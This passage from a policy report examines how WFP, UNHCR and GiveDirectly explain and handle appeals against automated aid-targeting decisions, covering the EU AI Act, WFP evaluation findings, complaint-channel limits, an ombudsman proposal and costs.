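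It is harder to tell whether the Act applies to WFP, which has its headquarters in an EU country. The Act exempts international organisations only for certain kinds of police and judicial cooperation, but it is unclear whether WFP counts as a public authority under the Act. The answer hardly matters in practice, because no regulator could enforce the Act against WFP.

The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a points list would fall outside it, and a simple regression like the one in Lebanon might too.

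### What agencies promise in their own rules

Because outside law covers so little of this work, the agencies' own rules matter more. The table compares what the agencies offer someone who disputes a decision.

| Rules | Explanation | Human review | Correction of data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN personal data principles (2018) | How the agency uses the data | None specified | Information on how to request it | None specified |
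| UN principles on ethical AI (2022) | Reasons for a decision that AI informed | Human oversight of the system, but no individual appeal | Left to data protection rules | Investigation of harm, with no set outcome |
| UNHCR's data policies (2015 and 2022) | How and why UNHCR uses the data | No general appeal against aid decisions | On request | A complaint within UNHCR |
| WFP's data and targeting rules | Selection criteria and how long aid should last | An appeal, where the country office has a working process | On request | A place on the list, if there is room |
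| Core Humanitarian Standard (2024) | Information about people's rights and the support available | Staff must handle complaints | Through a complaint | The organisation must address the complaint |
| GiveDirectly's AI framework (2024) | A general account of how the model works | An in-person assessment instead, where feasible | Requests about use, storage and deletion | No appeal against a score |

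In every row, the organisation that made the decision also handles the objection. The UN principles on AI, which cover both WFP and UNHCR, promise the fullest explanation, but an agency could avoid that promise by deciding that its formula is not AI. The Core Humanitarian Standard, a set of nine commitments that aid organisations adopt voluntarily, has the advantage that organisations can have outside auditors check their compliance. However, the auditors examine the organisation as a whole and do not rule on one family's ration.

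*GiveDirectly's approach to responsible AI/ML* (Lummis, Luk and Ramprasad, 2024) commits the charity to checking each model for bias against vulnerable groups and to abandoning it if staff cannot correct the bias. In programmes in Malawi and Bangladesh in 2022 and 2023, GiveDirectly offered everyone an in-person survey as an alternative to a phone-based assessment, so people could refuse to have their phone records analysed and still apply.

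The charity also promises to compare methods before choosing one. In Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, it tested models that used phone records, census data or both. It chose census data alone because that model was the most accurate, although J-PAL lists the programme among those that used phone data. The explanation that Lummis and colleagues have in mind is general, such as examples of how phone use relates to spending, so it would not tell a woman who fell just below the cut-off why she did.

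Rules also differ on how much data an agency should demand. WFP's guidance on emergencies describes biometric registration as "indispensable" in many conflicts, whereas the ICRC never makes biometrics a condition of aid.

### Explanations and appeals in seven countries

The best evidence on how WFP's rules work in practice is an evaluation of its targeting that WFP commissioned from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin. The evaluators visited the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Jordan, Nigeria, South Sudan and Sri Lanka, and studied Haiti and the Dominican Republic remotely. They did 301 interviews, held focus groups with 423 people and surveyed 91 employees from 52 country offices. They finished collecting data in May 2025, so they saw only the start of that year's cuts.

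Most community members understood and approved of WFP's aim of helping the most vulnerable, but far fewer understood how it chose recipients. In Jordan, WFP used a proxy means test developed by the World Bank, which was so complex that WFP staff and partner organisations could not explain its results to refugees. Most community leaders thought they knew how selection worked, but they were thinking of simple categories such as family size and disability.

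In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, WFP withheld its scoring method even from its partners, to stop people from tailoring their answers. People guessed at the method and changed their answers anyway, sometimes in ways that hurt their chances. Secrecy also failed to prevent manipulation in Takaful, Jordan's state cash programme. Publishing every weight in the scoring method might make manipulation easier, but WFP could tell a refused family which facts it had recorded about them without revealing the weights.

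In surveys that the evaluators reviewed, more than 90% of respondents were also unsure how long their aid would last. Some country offices put off announcing cuts for fear of unrest, but in Sudan WFP explained its ration cuts openly, which helped to prevent trouble.

Appeals were even weaker. In every country where the evaluators consulted communities about appeals, people complained that they could not contest their exclusion or did not know who had the power to decide. Many offices plan for a fixed number of recipients in each area, buy the food and sign contracts with partners, and reserve no places for people who appeal successfully. Displaced families in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who arrive after registration typically wait six months for the next round. Jordan's office restored aid to some families who appealed after it changed its method in 2023, but it did not have the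 flexibility to do so when it cut the list again in 2024.

A rule in Haiti required partners to register at least 125 households for every 100 places, and then remove the extra 25 whatever the checks showed. Even if careful checks found that all 125 met the criteria, one in five would still be left off the list.

The South Sudan office keeps a contingency reserve and adjusts its distribution plans every month, so a more flexible system is possible even in a very poor and dangerous country.

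The evaluators recommended turning feedback channels into working appeals processes and allowing some flexibility in the lists. Management agreed only in part. According to WFP's *Management response to the recommendations from the summary report* (2026), a feedback channel can receive appeals but cannot decide them, so it should pass them to the unit responsible for targeting. This is reasonable, since hotline operators should not change ration lists, but it would leave the decision with the unit that made the selection. WFP promised guidance on appeals by June 2026, with a template for country offices and advice on leaving room for successful appeals, but the guidance will matter only if country offices hold places back.

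### Why few complaints prove little

WFP's auditors examined complaint channels in Syria and Algeria in late 2025. In both countries some people rarely used the hotline, but for different reasons.

In north-east Syria, calls to the hotline fell from nearly 2,000 in October 2024 to almost none in June 2025. WFP (2025) attributes this mainly to a lack of Syrian mobile coverage in the region. Nationwide, calls fell by only 19%, from 8,567 to 6,952, so calls from elsewhere rose slightly. A manager who looked only at the national total could have missed that calls from an entire region had almost stopped. Help desks run by partner organisations might have filled the gap, but staff did not systematically collect complaints made there.

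WFP's office in Syria used scripts to score households by fixed criteria, which is automation but not machine learning. Staff could override a score after an appeal, such as when a family had lost its income, but they did not systematically record these changes in the system. More than 900 households that the system had flagged as possible duplicates were still waiting for a decision after an average of 255 to 400 days. Auditors noted that such delays could exclude families from aid, although some flagged households stayed on the distribution lists.

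In Algeria, WFP helps about 134,000 refugees from Western Sahara in camps near Tindouf. Posters at clinics, shops and distribution points advertise free phone lines. WFP (2025) found that people knew about the channels but seldom used them, because they usually settled problems informally within the community. This may work well, since a neighbour or local leader can sometimes correct a mistake the same day, while a hotline case may take weeks.

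It works less well if the complaint is about the leader. Community structures and local partners also largely handle targeting, registration and distribution in these camps. The outside company that monitored distributions relied on community members too, and WFP suspended its work twice. The low number of calls may reflect satisfaction, or people may be reluctant to report a neighbour who controls their food.

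The invented example below shows why a count of complaints is not enough to answer the question. In each camp, the number of complaints equals the number of wrongly refused households multiplied by the three percentages.

| Camp | Wrongly refused households | Know about the channel | Can reach it | Are willing to use it | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel works well | 80 | 90% | 90% | 80% | 52 |
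| Few know about it | 800 | 9% | 90% | 80% | 52 |
| Poor phone coverage | 800 | 90% | 9% | 80% | 52 |
| People are afraid | 800 | 90% | 90% | 8% | 52 |

Three of the camps have ten times as many wrongly refused households as the fourth, but all four produce the same number of complaints. Trends in complaints can mislead in the same way. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, complaints about wrongful exclusion fell from 21.8% of all feedback in 2023 to 7.7% in 2024. The evaluators read this as a sign of better targeting, which it may be, but the share would also fall if people complained more about other things or had given up asking for a place.

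An agency can find out more by asking a random sample of people, including those it refused, whether they had a problem, knew where to report it and felt safe doing so. In 2023, WFP asked its recipients in Haiti about mistakes in selection. It found that 1.9% thought it had included people who should not have been on the list, while 23.5% thought it had left out people who should have been. These are the perceptions of people who received aid, but they suggest a problem that a low number of hotline complaints could hide, since WFP's Haiti office had no formal process for dealing with exclusion.

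### An independent ombudsman

An outside ombudsman could review an agency's decisions without ending its immunity. British aid organisations explored creating a humanitarian ombudsman after the aid response to the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. The sector chose voluntary standards instead, which eventually led to the Core Humanitarian Standard.

The UN has created such a body for people on the Security Council's al-Qaida sanctions list, who since 2009 have been able to ask an independent ombudsperson to review their case. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the full Council. Refugees who lose their rations cannot get the kind of independent review that this gives people whom governments suspect of financing terrorism.

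The sanctions ombudsperson, however, has handled only about a hundred cases, while WFP's hotline in Yemen alone had more than 52,000 open at the end of 2024. An aid ombudsman could not investigate them all. She could recheck a random sample of refusals, take up cases an agency had left unanswered for too long, and examine rules such as Haiti's that affect thousands of people at once. She would also need a guaranteed budget and the right to publish her findings, or the agency could ignore her.

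WFP's existing oversight bodies do not fill this role. Its *Annual report of the Independent Oversight Advisory Committee* (2026) describes meetings with managers, auditors and representatives of member states, but none with recipients. The committee advises the executive board and the executive director. It also endorsed longer gaps between audits, so auditors will visit high-risk country offices every 3.7 years instead of every two.

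### Publishing risks and sharing decisions

Publishing impact assessments would be cheaper. Before collecting data, an agency would state what it plans to collect, who could get hold of it, what mistakes the system might make and how people can object. It could leave out details that would help a hacker. Local groups could then point out, for example, that women in an area share phones or that a particular government has misused recipient lists before. WFP's record of late and outdated assessments suggests that a deadline matters as much as publication. In a sudden emergency, an agency could publish a two-page version first, then the full assessment before using the data to remove anyone from the recipient list.

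An assessment still leaves the agency in charge, so some reformers want affected people to help design the system. People consulted for WFP's evaluation made practical suggestions. Some Nigerians proposed smaller rations for the less vulnerable, or a rotation in which those left out this time would come first next time. Communities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo wanted permanent local committees and a way to register late arrivals. Communities in Sri Lanka asked WFP to post recipients' names publicly, which privacy advocates might not expect. Posting the names would let neighbours spot favouritism but would also reveal who was poor.

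Participation can also burden people unfairly. In some Nigerian camps, community representatives refused to rank their neighbours by need, and WFP had to abandon the exercise in a few places. Committees in the Democratic Republic of the Congo liked having a scorecard because they could point to it when they turned someone down. It therefore seems better to involve people in setting the criteria, the size of rations and the appeals process than to make them choose which neighbours go without aid.

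GiveDirectly consulted people before using phone data, interviewing 50 adults from its programmes in Malawi and Kenya in February 2024. Many, especially in cities, liked the idea of an instant assessment if it was accurate and brought the money sooner. Almost all trusted the charity with their phone records, but many feared that the data might reach people in their community who could harm them. Their trust is weak evidence of how people the charity had turned down would feel, since those interviewed were in its programmes.

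### Donor conditions and the cost of accountability

Donors have the most direct power over the agencies. Since 2019, they have tied an average of 64% of WFP's money to particular activities. After cases of diverted aid, including in Ethiopia, donors pressed WFP for stronger controls, and it began a worldwide programme of checks in 2023. The evaluators found that this had sped up improvements in targeting.

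But donors mainly want to know that their money did not go to the wrong people. The evaluators found that country offices had more established ways of reducing inclusion errors than exclusion errors. Donors could correct this imbalance by requiring agencies to measure both kinds of error, answer appeals within a fixed time and reserve some places for people whose appeals succeed. Asking only for more identity checks could make exclusion worse.

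Each of these reforms takes money or time that could go into feeding people, which is a serious objection when budgets are falling sharply. WFP's revenue fell by 33% in 2025, to $6.9 billion. If an ombudsman's office cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), it would take less than 0.1% of that revenue. The same money would buy a full food basket, at Kenya's price of $20 a month, for almost 21,000 people for a year.

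Agencies already spend heavily on choosing recipients. The yearly food security survey in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which WFP uses partly to set its selection criteria, costs about $1.5 million. WFP's accounts do not separate selection costs, so the share of its budget spent on selection is unknown. WFP introduced a template to track these costs, but none of the offices the evaluators studied had filled it in. Without such figures, neither WFP nor reformers can show whether appeals are too expensive.

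A rough calculation suggests that appeals are worth paying for when aid lasts several months. If reviewing an appeal costs $10 and one in five succeeds, each correction costs $50. A family of five on full rations receives food worth about $600 over six months, so the agency would spend about 8% of the aid's value to get it to a family that qualifies. For a single payment of $60, each correction would cost almost as much as the payment, and accepting more mistakes or giving everyone a smaller amount would make more sense.

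Other improvements cost very little. An agency that already sends text messages can add the reason for a refusal and a date by which it will answer an appeal. Holding back 2% of places requires no extra food, although some families have to wait until the agency releases the places it does not need. WFP's oversight committee has suggested that WFP consider making donors pay the cost of meeting the conditions they impose, which could help with the more expensive reforms.
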